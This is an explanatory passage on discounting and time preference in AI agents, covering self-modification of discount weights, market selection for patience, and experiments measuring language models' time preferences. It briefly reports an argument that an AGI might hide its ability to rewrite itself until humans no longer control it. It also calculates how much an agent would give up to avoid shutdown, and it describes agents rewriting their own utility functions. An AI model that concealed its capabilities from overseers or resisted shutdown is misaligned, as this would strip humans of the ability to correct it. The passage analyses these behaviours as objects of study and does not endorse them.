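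The end doesn't have to come at a known time, but it isn't enough for the agent to be certain that it will come. If rewards are limited in size, what matters is that the expected number of steps is finite. This is true of the fragile robot, which lasts 100 steps on average. But suppose that the agent is as unsure about its hazard rate as in Sozou's model, so that its chance of lasting D steps is 1/(1 + D). It will almost certainly end at some point, since this chance falls towards zero. But the expected number of steps is

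1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …

which grows without limit, so a reward of 1 at every step has an infinite expected total.

A short-lived agent can still face the difficulties of an endless future if it cares about what happens after it stops running. A program that runs for a week but aims to keep a reservoir full forever faces all of them, because it has to rank endless streams of water levels.

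## Would a capable agent change its own time preference?

The axioms permit almost any discount rate, but a capable agent might not keep the one it starts with. It might change the rate by rewriting its own code. More patient rivals might end up with most of the resources. The agent might also get better at predicting the future, which can look like growing patience even if its goals stay the same.

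### Freezing today's weights

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, predicted that AI systems able to improve themselves would remove any irrationality that others could exploit but preserve their utility functions, which score outcomes by how strongly the system prefers them. Competitors put pressure only on the weaknesses they are currently exploiting, but a system that examines its own design can also look for weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet.

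For a delay-based hyperbolic discounter, the two predictions seem to conflict, because its discount curve is both part of what it wants and the source of its weakness. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) describes a way to satisfy both. Its example is an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that discounts by 1/(1 + D), where D is the delay in days. On Monday, the AGI values a payoff of 16 due on Tuesday at 8 and a payoff of 30 due on Wednesday at 10, so it prefers the 30. On Tuesday, it values the 30 at only 15, so it will take the 16.

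If the agent can rewrite itself on Monday, it can make its later selves keep using Monday's weights. After m days, it will give a reward D days ahead a weight of 1/(1 + m + D), which is the original curve still measured from that Monday. On Tuesday it again values the earlier reward at 8 and the later one at 10, so it waits. By Monday's weights the change is worth 2, so the agent would accept any loss smaller than that to make it.

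An agent's frozen discount weights depend on when it freezes them. Suppose one copy of a program freezes its weights on day 0 and another on day 9. On day 10, each can have 60 immediately or 100 in two days. The first copy values the 100 at 84.6 and waits, while the second values it at 50 and takes the 60. Neither copy is vulnerable to a money pump or has any reason to adopt the other's weights.

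Freezing has very different results for different agents.

| Weights on day 0 | What the agent does after freezing them |
|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, 1/(1 + D) | Grows more patient with age: one more day's wait costs 50 per cent on day 0, 9 per cent on day 9 and 1 per cent on day 99 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9 | Discounts exponentially from day 1, with γ = 0.9 |
| Full weight for the next 100 days, none after that | Treats days 0 to 99 equally, then cares about nothing |
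| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | Same as before |
| Neutral | Same as before |

The agent in the third row has what Lattimore and Hutter call a constant horizon. Freezing its weights would give it a fixed lifetime instead, which they show is consistent. Their agent that looked only one step ahead never stopped to collect its reward. If it froze its weights at the first step, it would stop at the second, as planned, and collect 2/3.

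The hyperbolic agent comes to look almost neutral over short delays. On day 999, waiting one more day reduces a reward's weight by only 0.1 per cent, but the agent still gives a reward 1,000 days later half the weight of an immediate one. Freezing produces neutrality between later dates only if the agent was already neutral between them, as the language model was when it gave every later conversation a weight of 0.5. Self-modification offers the agent consistency, which it can have with almost any set of weights.

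### Agents with no reason to change

An exponential discounter with γ = 0.5 a day prefers 60 now to 100 in two days, because it values the 100 at 25. If it raised its γ to 0.9, it would choose the 100. By its present standards, that choice would lose 35, so it has no reason to raise γ. A neutral agent has no reason to start discounting either, and the hedonist with fixed weights has no reason to start caring about Tuesdays.

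Parfit's original hedonist does have a reason to change, though most people would think the change made him worse. On Monday, after moving his operation to Tuesday, he would sacrifice as many as 11 units of pleasure to keep himself from caring about the pain on Tuesday and moving the operation back. If he could rewrite himself on a Monday, he would become the hedonist with fixed weights and suffer the 50 units of pain.

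Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) show in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that these predictions depend heavily on how the agent evaluates its future. They compare three kinds of agent that can rewrite their policy or utility function at any step.

- A realistic agent predicts how its modified self will act, and judges the results by its current utility function.
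- An ignorant agent also uses its current utility function, but assumes that it will go on choosing as it does now, whatever it does to its code.
- A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have by then.

They prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are optimal by its original standards. The ignorant agent is indifferent between harmless and harmful changes, so it may damage itself by accident. The hedonistic agent does best by adopting a utility function that gives everything the top score, so a hedonistic chess program would stop trying to win.

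Everitt and colleagues assume exponential discounting with the same γ throughout. The policies available to the agent include ones suited to a different γ, so their theorem implies that a realistic exponential discounter won't switch to one that is worse by its current γ. The theorem doesn't apply to a delay-based hyperbolic discounter, because the plan that is best by tomorrow's standards may not be best by today's. A naive hyperbolic discounter is much like the ignorant agent. It expects to keep to its plan anyway, so it sees no benefit in freezing its weights.

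A hedonistic agent that could also rewrite its discount factor γ might become very patient just to increase its score. A reward of 1 at every step is worth a total of 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99, so the agent could increase its score tenfold by raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99. If it expected penalties instead of rewards, it would lower γ to 0.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) concludes that an agent won't modify its utility function or its temporal discount if it judges changes by its present values and makes only strict improvements.

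These results assume that the agent always chooses the best option open to it. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) relaxes this assumption. If an agent's only fault is that its γ differs from the one its designers wanted, the ability to rewrite itself does no further harm. The agent keeps the wrong γ, and the resulting loss doesn't grow over time.

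The prospects are worse for an agent whose choices can fall short of the best by some small amount ε. With rewards between 0 and 1, the value it may have lost after t steps of self-modification is, in the worst case,

ε/γ^(t − 1), up to a maximum of 1/(1 − γ),

where the maximum is everything it could have earned from then on. With ε = 0.01, the loss could be total after about 920 steps at γ = 0.99 and after only 67 at γ = 0.9. The reason is that a discounter gives little weight to damage that starts many steps ahead, so a change that will eventually ruin it can look like a tiny mistake. Tětek and colleagues stress that an actual agent may do much better than this. Still, a heavy discounter seems to have a weaker hold on its own goals, including its time preference.

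### Exceptions

Bostrom calls the tendency to preserve one's final goals goal-content integrity, and lists several situations in which an agent might change them anyway. For example, storing a complicated goal might use more resources than it is worth, or the agent might have a goal about what its goals should be. The exception that matters most for time preference arises when others can see the agent's goals. Omohundro credits a version of this exception to Carl Shulman.

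Suppose an agent can cooperate with a partner every day and receive 3 each time. If it cheats, it gets 5 that day and 1 a day from then on, because the partner will never cooperate with it again. An agent with a discount factor γ below 0.5 will cheat, so a partner who can read its code will refuse to cooperate from the start, leaving it with 1 a day. If γ is 0.4, that is worth 1.67 to the agent. If the agent raised γ to 0.6 and let the partner check, it would get 3 a day, which is worth 5 even when discounted at the old γ.

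So an exponential discounter can have a reason to become more patient. But it could get the same deal without changing γ by adopting the goal of keeping its agreements, as Bostrom suggests. Somebody could also pay it to become less patient, so this exception doesn't favour any particular discount rate.

Miller and Yampolskiy also give reasons why a hyperbolic discounter might not freeze its weights. Its creators may have blocked such changes, or it may dislike being altered. It may wait until humans no longer control it, to avoid revealing that it can rewrite itself. Or it may be in a hurry, because in an expanding universe an AI that stops to edit its preferences permanently loses some resources it could have reached. This last reason would explain only a short delay.

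They add that an agent may prefer to bind its future self in other ways, perhaps by making that self less intelligent or less well informed so that it defers to the earlier plan. This seems a risky way to get what freezing would achieve directly. *Who Are I* (2021) treats planning around one's future disobedience as the rational choice when no useful commitment device is available. Self-modification is a commitment device that people lack, so an AI that could modify itself would need to compromise with its later selves less often.

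Their last reason is relativity. If a copy of the agent travels at close to the speed of light, less time passes for the copy than for the original. Suppose both froze their weights before the trip, and when they meet again the original has aged ten years and the copy four. One more year's wait now lowers a reward's value by 8 per cent for the original and 17 per cent for the copy, so they will disagree about whether to take 87 now or 100 in a year. They could avoid this by agreeing beforehand to use the original's clock.

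Miller and Yampolskiy think that if an AGI's utility function emerged unpredictably from its code, it would almost certainly be time-inconsistent, since most possible discount functions are. This doesn't follow, because some discount functions may be more likely to emerge than others. Standard reinforcement learning uses exponential discounting or none, and both are time-consistent.

### Why patient agents end up with the wealth

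An impatient agent that never changes its time preference may still lose influence over time, because it spends what a patient agent would invest. Frank Ramsey conjectured in 1928 that a society would eventually divide into patient households that owned all the capital and impatient ones that owned none.

Suppose agents A and B each have wealth of 100, live on their investments and earn 4 per cent a year. A has an annual discount factor, γ, of 0.98, and B has one of 0.95. If each agent's utility is the logarithm of its spending, it does best to spend a fraction 1 − γ of its wealth every year and invest the rest. A therefore spends 2 per cent and B 5 per cent. A's wealth grows by about 1.9 per cent a year, since 0.98 × 1.04 ≈ 1.019, while B's shrinks by 1.2 per cent.

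| Year | A's wealth | B's wealth | A's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 50 | 259 | 55 | 83% |
| 100 | 670 | 30 | 96% |
| 200 | 4,486 | 9 | 99.8% |

The economist Hayashi describes the same split for any constant interest rate. Some households' wealth grows without limit, while others' falls to zero or to subsistence level. At 4 per cent, the dividing line is a γ of 1/1.04, or about 0.96. In a whole economy, the interest rate falls as capital accumulates, which raises the line until only the most patient household is above it.

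Robert Becker proved in 1980 that the most patient household holds all the capital in the steady state of such an economy. Mitra and Sorger (2013) confirmed Ramsey's conjecture in his original setting, with continuous time and no borrowing. They showed that the most patient household owns all the capital after some finite time, though the others can still live on their wages.

Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved that who survives depends entirely on discount factors and beliefs in economies where nobody can gain any more from trade without somebody else losing. Trade reaches that point when markets are complete, meaning that people can insure against or bet on every eventuality.

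A large enough advantage in accuracy can outweigh an advantage in patience. Suppose that A and B can now bet on whether each year will be wet or dry. The chance of a wet year is 65 per cent. B knows this, but A thinks it is 50 per cent and never learns. With logarithmic utility, each agent divides its investments between the two outcomes in proportion to its beliefs. The ratio of A's wealth to B's is then multiplied by

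- (0.98 × 0.50)/(0.95 × 0.65) ≈ 0.79 after a wet year
- (0.98 × 0.50)/(0.95 × 0.35) ≈ 1.47 after a dry year.

After a century with 65 wet years, A's share of the wealth has fallen from 50 per cent to about 19 per cent, although A is the more patient of the two.

Tastes can matter as well. *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses* (2011) finds that in a growing economy, the agent that is effectively less risk-averse survives. Part of the reason applies even without risk. In the standard model, an agent's spending grows at (r − ρ)/θ, where r is the interest rate, ρ is the agent's discount rate and θ measures how quickly extra spending loses its value. Suppose the economy grows by 2 per cent a year and the interest rate is 6 per cent. A patient agent with ρ = 2 per cent and θ = 3 increases its spending by 1.3 per cent a year. A less patient one with ρ = 4 per cent and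 θ = 1 increases its spending by 2 per cent a year, and gradually comes to account for nearly all spending. The patient agent saves less because it expects to be richer later, when extra money will do it much less good.

Blume and Easley also show that their conclusions may fail when markets are incomplete. For example, an impatient agent that can't buy insurance may save a lot as a precaution. In a later paper, they prove that the conditions they and others had found necessary for a trader's survival are not sufficient. The division into rich and poor can also break down if owners die and leave their wealth to less patient heirs, or if agents become less patient as they get richer.

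Even where selection works as Ramsey expected, it favours the most patient competitor, which need not be neutral. An agent with γ = 0.95 would end up with almost all the wealth if its rivals had γ = 0.9. A fully neutral agent in the example would invest all its wealth every year and never spend any.

Losing the competition does not show that B was irrational. B spends more than A in each of the first 30 years, which are the years B cares about most, so by its own standards it would have been worse off saving like A. Ramsey's result predicts who will hold resources, which matters if AI systems come to own and reinvest wealth. It applies less directly to today's trading programs, because a program can reinvest only what its owner leaves in the account.

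Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, study learning programs in markets where nobody spends anything, so patience has no effect. They measure a program's regret, which is how far its wealth growth falls short of that of the best fixed investment rule in hindsight. A program survives only if its regret never exceeds any competitor's by more than some constant. If the gap grows even as slowly as the logarithm of the number of rounds, the program's share of the wealth shrinks towards zero.

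A Bayesian learner that starts with a finite list of hypotheses, including the true one, will drive many good learning algorithms out of the market. But if every hypothesis on the list is even slightly wrong, the Bayesian loses to them. So a market may select for accurate prediction even among agents that want the same thing.

### Better forecasts that look like patience

Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson show in *Myopia and Discounting* that an agent's accuracy can also affect how patient it seems. Their agent is perfectly patient, but it has to estimate future rewards by simulating them, and its simulations are noisy. Since it knows this, it combines each simulation with its prior, which is what it would expect before thinking about that particular reward.

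Suppose that the prior is a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of V. A simulation of a reward D years away is right on average, but has normally distributed noise with a variance of N × D. By Bayes' rule, the agent should give the simulation a weight of

V/(V + N × D) = 1/(1 + αD), where α = N/V

and give the rest of the weight to the prior mean. Since that mean is 0, a reward truly worth 100 gets an average estimate of 100/(1 + αD). The agent chooses as if it were a hyperbolic discounter, although it cares equally about every year.

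The curve is hyperbolic because the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay. If the variance instead grew exponentially, as V × (e^(cD) − 1), the weight would be e^(−cD) and the agent would look like an exponential discounter.

If the agent gets better at forecasting, the curve flattens. The table starts with α = 0.25, then shows the effect of reducing the typical error to a half and to a tenth of its original size.

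| Delay in years | Original errors | Errors half as large | Errors a tenth as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.89 |

Gabaix and Laibson accordingly predict that an agent will seem more patient if it is more intelligent, has more relevant experience or thinks longer about the choice, and less patient if it is distracted. The same agent could therefore seem patient about a subject it knows well and impatient about one it doesn't.

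Its preferences can also reverse as rewards come closer. With α = 1 a day, its average estimates for 60 on day 10 and 100 on day 12 match the values the hyperbolic discounter gave them. It therefore tends to prefer the 100 on day 0 and the 60 on day 10. This reversal isn't a failure of dynamic consistency, because the agent has made new estimates in the meantime. It doesn't want to bind itself on day 0, because it expects its later estimates to be more accurate. If it froze its day-0 weights, it would continue to distrust its forecasts after they had improved.

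We can tell the two agents apart by offering each a trade. A hyperbolic discounter that foresees its reversal will give up some reward for a commitment device, while a patient agent with noisy forecasts will give up some to keep its options open. Another test is to offer rewards that are worse than the agent expects. Suppose its prior mean is 50 and α is 0.25. At a delay of ten years, its average estimate of a reward worth 100 is about 64, which looks like discounting. But its average estimate of a reward worth 20 is about 41, so the delay makes it overvalue that reward, which no ordinary discounter would do.

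Better forecasting can't make an agent temporally neutral if it also has a pure time preference. Suppose an agent has γ = 0.9 a year and noisy forecasts with α = 0.25 and a prior mean of 0. A reward ten years away then has an average weight of 0.35 × 0.29, or about 0.10. As the noise disappears, the weight rises only to 0.35. Someone who measured only the agent's choices might think it had come to care more about the future, but its γ would still be 0.9.

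## What time preferences do language models show?

Designers choose the discount factor γ of a reinforcement learning agent, but nobody sets a number for how a language model weighs money this year against money next year. Most training does not discount a reward given at the end of a response, but this does not determine whether the model will advise a user to take $100 now or wait for more. Researchers therefore infer a model's time preference from its choices, as psychologists do with people.

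### How steeply do models discount money?

Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, offered nine models a choice between a smaller sum now and $1,000 after a delay of between one month and 50 years. They looked for the immediate sum at which each model switched, and asked every question 100 times because a model's answers vary. To pass their competence test, a model had to prefer some money to none and value the $1,000 less as the delay grew. Only three models passed, including GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, and all three discounted more steeply than people do.

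Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026), in *EconEvals*, tested 16 newer models released between May 2024 and November 2025. They asked each model to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years. They raised the later sum in small steps, asked each question 20 times, and swapped the order of the options in half the repetitions. Then they found the annual interest rate that best matched each model's choices.

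The rates ranged from 3.8 per cent for GPT-5 mini to 11.4 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At the lower rate, $100 now is worth about $104 in a year, and at the higher rate about $112. Newer models' choices also fitted a single rate more closely. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.75 and GPT-5 scored 0.98.

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used the Kirby questionnaire, a standard test for people. Its 27 items are choices such as $31 today or $85 in seven days. The answers give an estimate of k in the hyperbolic formula 1/(1 + kD), where D is the delay in days, so a reward loses half its value after 1/k days.

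| Who answered | k per day | Days until a reward loses half its value |
|---|---|---|
| People in a control group | 0.013 | 77 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 400 |
| Qwen3-8B, a Claude model and a Gemini model | 0.0016 | 625 |

On this measure the models are five to eight times more patient than people, whereas Ross and colleagues found them less patient. The two studies used different models, sums and delays, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to newer models.

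The two 2026 results don't agree well either. An agent with a k of 0.0016 needs $104.80 in 30 days to give up $100 now. In the experiment by Fish and colleagues, even the least patient model needed only about $102.10 to wait a month. So a model that looks very patient on one test may look rather impatient by the standards of another.

### Do the choices follow a hyperbola?

The shape of a model's discount curve matters because an agent that applies a hyperbolic curve afresh at each moment can be exploited. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested the shape by having models choose between $1,000 now and 0.5 to 30 times that amount after a delay of one to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that a model valued as much as $1,000 now, then fitted exponential and hyperbolic curves to these estimates.

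GPT-4o's choices fit a hyperbolic curve closely and an exponential curve poorly. Across models, the hyperbolic fit improved with scale while the exponential fit got worse. This comparison excludes models whose answers did not produce a consistent curve.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models put considerable weight on the future. That doesn't follow from the shape of the discount curve alone, which shows how the discount rate changes with delay but not how high it is. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 a month gives a reward five years away a weight of under 2 per cent, while an exponential discounter with γ = 0.99 a month gives it 55 per cent.

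A hyperbolic discounter's implied annual rate should fall as the delay grows. Fish and colleagues report this rate separately for each delay, although they did not fit hyperbolas.

| Model | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.6% | 6.9% | 5.7% | 9.0% |
| o4-mini | 3.1% | 4.1% | 3.7% | 4.7% |
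| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| Imaginary agent: constant 9%, plus $1.33 for any wait | 24.7% | 11.5% | 10.2% | 9.2% |

GPT-4o's discount rate falls by half, in line with the earlier result, but GPT-5's is almost constant and o4-mini's rises. Of the 16 models, nine had a lower rate at five years than at one month, six had a higher one and one had the same. So the trend towards hyperbolic curves doesn't seem to have continued in any simple way.

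The last row shows that a falling rate need not come from a hyperbolic discount function. The imaginary agent discounts exponentially, but it also wants a fixed $1.33 for waiting at all. That fee is large compared with the interest over one month, but small compared with the interest over five years. The agent's rates are close to those of Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

Fish and colleagues suggest an explanation of this kind, and Gemini's written reasoning fits it. In one of 20 trials, the model chose $100 now over $105 in a month. Its stated reasons were the value of having cash available, the risk that the payer would default, and the trouble of tracking a payment for an extra $5.

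Some small models don't discount the way people usually do. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) varied the delay and the premium, which is the percentage by which the later payment exceeded the sooner one, and estimated how each affected the chance that a model would wait. Qwen3-4B needed a smaller premium to wait longer, even though it reasoned in writing before it answered. The larger Qwen3-8B needed a bigger premium to wait longer, as expected, but it discounted only weakly over short delays. People's discounting is usually hyperbolic, which means it is strong over short delays.

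### How stable are the answers?

Trivial changes to the prompt seem to have little effect on large models. Fish and colleagues repeated their experiment on six models with 36 different names for the user. Differences between the models explained about 98 per cent of the variation in the implied rate, and the names had no significant effect.

Direct instructions have more influence. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh et al., 2025) compared models' choices under future-oriented and present-oriented prompts. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later options when the prompt was future-oriented. This responsiveness is useful in an assistant whose users have different plans, but it also means that a measured discount rate may reflect the prompt as much as the model.

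The method of questioning can matter even more. For each of the 27 items in the questionnaire, Rios-Sialer and colleagues also searched for the later sum at which the model would switch its choice, going up to 20 times the immediate sum. Qwen3-4B switched on 26 items. The median k from these switch points was 0.018, seven times the estimate from its ordinary answers.

When Qwen3-4B reasoned in writing first, it had a switching point on only ten items. On one item, it preferred $31 today to $620 in seven days after mentioning inflation in its reasoning. A hyperbolic discounter would make that choice only with a k above 2.7 a day, more than 1,000 times the questionnaire estimate. Qwen3-8B changed in the other direction, from eight switching points without reasoning to 12 with it.

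Qwen3-4B's stated reasons were not a reliable guide to its choice. In one case, playing a heroin patient, it took $47 today over $924 in 160 days but chose to wait for $925. Its reasoning was almost the same both times and argued for taking the money now, which is more worrying than the sharp change in choice. Rios-Sialer and colleagues count such sharp changes as evidence of incoherence, which seems wrong, since any consistent discounter has to switch at some amount.

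The same role made Qwen3-8B unusually patient. When it reasoned before answering, it chose the later sum on 22 of the 27 original items, often mentioning recovery and self-control. It even chose to wait 117 days for $54 that it could have had immediately. Real heroin patients discount about twice as steeply as other people, so the model seems to have drawn on what people write about recovery rather than how patients choose.

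### Can models respect a deadline?

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also ran a test in which the right answer doesn't depend on the discount rate. They gave each of 30 models 960 prompts offering a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum ($100,000, $300,000 or $500,000) in ten years. Most prompts stated a time horizon for the decision. If the horizon is one, two or five years, only the $20,000 arrives in time, so a coherent agent should take it.

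The table gives the percentage of choices for the ten-year payment.

| Model | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years | 50 years | No horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55 | 82 | 92 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 47 | 50 | 53 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 97 | 94 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 100 | 82 | 88 |

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 almost always respected the deadline, while the first Qwen model usually didn't. The second Qwen model mostly picked whichever option came first in the prompt, which made it look undecided between one and five years.

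Rios-Sialer and colleagues argue that the Claude models follow a crude rule of taking the early payment for any horizon under ten years, rather than reasoning about the deadline. The evidence is stronger for the smaller Claude models, whose answers depended heavily on the order of the options at horizons of 20 and 50 years. It is weak for Opus 4.7, because a coherent agent would also switch at ten years, when the larger payment arrives. Moving that payment to year seven would distinguish the two explanations, because an agent that understood the deadline would then switch at seven years, while one following the crude rule would still switch at ten.

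When the prompt stated no horizon, most choices by the four models in the table favoured the later payment. These choices don't show temporal neutrality, because an agent that discounted at 15 per cent a year would also choose $100,000 in ten years over $20,000 in six months, a return of about 18 per cent a year. GPT-5.4 chose the $100,000 only 62.5 per cent of the time, but it always chose the later payment when it was $300,000, a return of about 33 per cent a year.

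For some models, even the direction of the preference depended on the order in which the prompt listed the options. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the later payment 94 per cent of the time when it was listed second and 17 per cent when it was listed first. Its average of 55 per cent is far from its rate in either order.

### Waiting for a second marshmallow

In the experiments so far, the model answers questions, but its answers have no consequences. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) instead tests whether an agent will wait for a larger reward. It adapts the Stanford marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or get two by waiting. At each of 20 steps, the agent could take a reward of 1 and end the episode, or continue towards a reward of 2 at the end.

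The experiments covered 84,540 episodes with eight models, most of them small or fairly old, such as GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B. Averaged over the experimental conditions, the agent took the smaller reward early in 17.6 per cent of episodes, and at the first step in 6.2 per cent.

The role assigned in the prompt had a large effect. At any given step, the odds of taking the marshmallow were 8.7 times as high for agents cast as children, and 5.6 times as high for those cast as older people, as for those cast as adults. Telling an agent that it craved marshmallows raised the odds about fourfold compared with not mentioning its tastes. Whether agents could see what others were doing made almost no difference to how often they gave in.

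An exponential discounter takes the marshmallow at the first step if its γ is below about 0.966 per step, since 0.966^20 is about one half. But discounting can't explain why some agents waited and then gave in. The smaller reward is always available immediately, while the larger one gets nearer at every step. If the larger reward was worth waiting for with 20 steps to go, it is worth even more with five to go, for both exponential and hyperbolic discounters.

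Yet nearly two-thirds of the early endings came after the agent had already waited at least once. Changing preferences could explain this, but so could chance, because Bogdanov and colleagues used a setting that makes a model's answers partly random. An agent with a 1 per cent chance of stopping at random at each step would end about 18 per cent of episodes early, close to the rate they found.

The agents' explanations for giving in varied with when they gave in. Among those that gave in during the first six steps, 43 per cent cited impulse or craving. Among those that gave in during the last six, 16 per cent cited impulse or craving and 20 per cent cited fatigue. Bogdanov and colleagues, who don't think the agents were tired, suggest that models have learned how people write about self-control, and that someone who has waited for 15 minutes has more to say about waiting.

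### Looking for the preference inside a model

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also looked for the source of these choices inside Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model that tended to pick the first option when it faced a deadline. This model processes text through a stack of 36 layers. One of their methods was activation patching. They ran the model on two prompts with different time horizons, copied one part's internal activity from the first run into the second, and checked whether the answer changed. If it did, that part had helped to produce the choice.

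Four methods of this general kind pointed to layers 17 to 35 (counting from 0), and three of them singled out the attention component of layer 24. Attention brings information from earlier words to the word the model is processing. The preference for the sooner or later option became clear only at the boundary between the user's message and the model's reply.

To change the preference, the researchers found a direction in the model's internal activity that distinguished long-term from short-term answers, and added a multiple of it while the model was running. At layer 22, this made the odds of a long-term answer about 3.4 times as high. Subtracting it made short-term answers more likely. In open-ended writing, adding it shifted the model from dealing with immediate problems to discussing strategy. Larger multiples made the writing worse.

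This is better evidence than a questionnaire that something inside the model affects its choices between sooner and later. But the location is imprecise, since layers 17 to 35 make up more than half of the model. The same layers also carry unrelated information about how reliable a chain of reasoning has been so far. The identified direction makes long-term answers more likely, but it isn't a discount factor, because it doesn't measure how much weight the model gives to a reward in ten years.

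### What money questions leave out

Interest rates can explain why a model giving advice prefers money now, just as they can for a person. Fish and colleagues asked their models to choose for a user, but told them nothing about the user's savings, debts or investments. A model that gave equal weight to the user's well-being now and later should still discount money at the interest rate it thinks the user faces.

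A further experiment supports this reading. When the prompt specified an interest rate, from 1 to 20 per cent, the 15 models that Fish and colleagues tested this way chose correctly at least 94 per cent of the time. The models can evidently apply almost any rate on request. The rates they used without instructions, 3.8 to 11.4 per cent, could be a guess about the user's finances, perhaps with some allowance for risk. A pure time preference is also possible, but nothing in the choices favours it.

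A model's answers to different kinds of money question may also be inconsistent with each other. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a person's tastes and asked about flights, apartments and hotels. Suppose a model answers that the person would pay at most $300 for one flight and $250 for another. If both tickets have the same price, it should also answer that the second would have to be $50 cheaper for the person to be indifferent. Ford and colleagues found large and persistent departures from this pattern. Their questions weren't about time, but their results are a reason not to assume that a discount rate from one kind of question will hold for another.

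Mazeika and colleagues found that a single utility function described models' choices better as the models got larger. They used only one type of question, a forced choice between two outcomes, so a model that was consistent in their study could still be inconsistent across question formats.

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 are the newest models named in these experiments. More capable models have come out since, and GPT-4o and GPT-5 differ enough that we shouldn't assume they choose in the same way.

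### A test for preference reversals

Ross et al., Mazeika et al. and Fish et al. all fitted their curves to choices between money now and money later, all made at a single point in time. As in the example of the two agents choosing between 60 and 100, such a curve can't show whether the model's preference would reverse as time passes. The marshmallow test covers many steps, but its smaller reward is always available immediately, so it can't reveal this kind of reversal either.

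A suitable test would offer the same pair of dated rewards twice, once far ahead and once when the first is due. One more question, about a pair that starts today, would allow us to check all three of the properties that Halevy measured in students:

1. The prompt gives the date as 1 January. Would you choose $100 today or a larger sum on 31 January?
2. The date is still 1 January. Would you choose $100 on 30 June or the larger sum on 30 July?
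3. The date is now 30 June. Would you choose $100 today or the larger sum on 30 July?

If the larger sum needed to make the model wait differs between questions 2 and 3, the model is dynamically inconsistent. A difference between questions 1 and 2 violates stationarity, and a difference between questions 1 and 3 violates time invariance.

The larger sum must be chosen carefully. The next table gives the later sum that would be exactly as good as $100, first for payments 30 days apart and then for payments a year apart. It uses the values of k from the Kirby questionnaire and assumes that the agent restarts its discount curve from each new present.

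| k per day | 30 days apart, first due today | 30 days apart, first due in 180 days | 1 year apart, first due today | 1 year apart, first due in 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.013 (people) | $139.00 | $111.68 | $574.50 | $119.19 |
| 0.0025 (Qwen3-4B) | $107.50 | $105.17 | $191.25 | $116.40 |
| 0.0016 (Qwen3-8B) | $104.80 | $103.73 | $158.40 | $114.90 |

The agent reverses its choice only if the later sum lies between the two figures for the same gap between payments. For Qwen3-8B and payments 30 days apart, that range is about a dollar wide, so an experimenter could easily miss it. With payments a year apart and five years' notice, the range is more than $40. The questionnaire covers much shorter delays, so the figures for payments a year apart only suggest where to look for reversals.

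Researchers would also have to rule out other causes of a reversal. The imaginary agent that wants $1.33 for the bother of waiting would also reverse, because both payments involve a wait in question 2 but only the later one does in question 3. The prompt should therefore state that both payments are certain and will arrive automatically. Asking question 2 repeatedly on the same date would show how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. Using rewards that can't earn interest, such as hours of pain relief for a patient whose condition will stay the same, would get closer to measuring pure time preference.

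Experimenters can control what a language model remembers, which they can't do with a human subject. If they ask the model to choose again later in a new conversation, it doesn't know what it chose before, so a consistent answer is evidence that its preferences are stable. If it can still see the record of its earlier choice, it may be consistent only because it is sticking to a plan. A model that reverses its choice only when it can't see that record has the preferences of a hyperbolic discounter, but it may be harder to exploit as long as it has the record.

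## How does discounting affect an agent's reasons to seek power and avoid shutdown?

An agent's time preference affects how much it would give up now for equipment, money or a longer life, because these are useful mainly for what they bring later.

### The price of a steady income

Suppose an agent can pay 50 for a machine that will earn it 1 at every step, starting with the next one. With a discount factor of γ, that income is worth

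γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ)

which is more than 50 only if γ exceeds 50/51, or about 0.98. At γ = 0.9 the machine is worth 9, and at γ = 0.99 it is worth 99.

The value of survival to an agent is the discounted sum of the rewards it would receive by staying on. If it receives a reward of 1 per step for as long as it runs, it would give up as much as 9 units of immediate reward to avoid being shut down with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, and as much as 99 with γ = 0.99.

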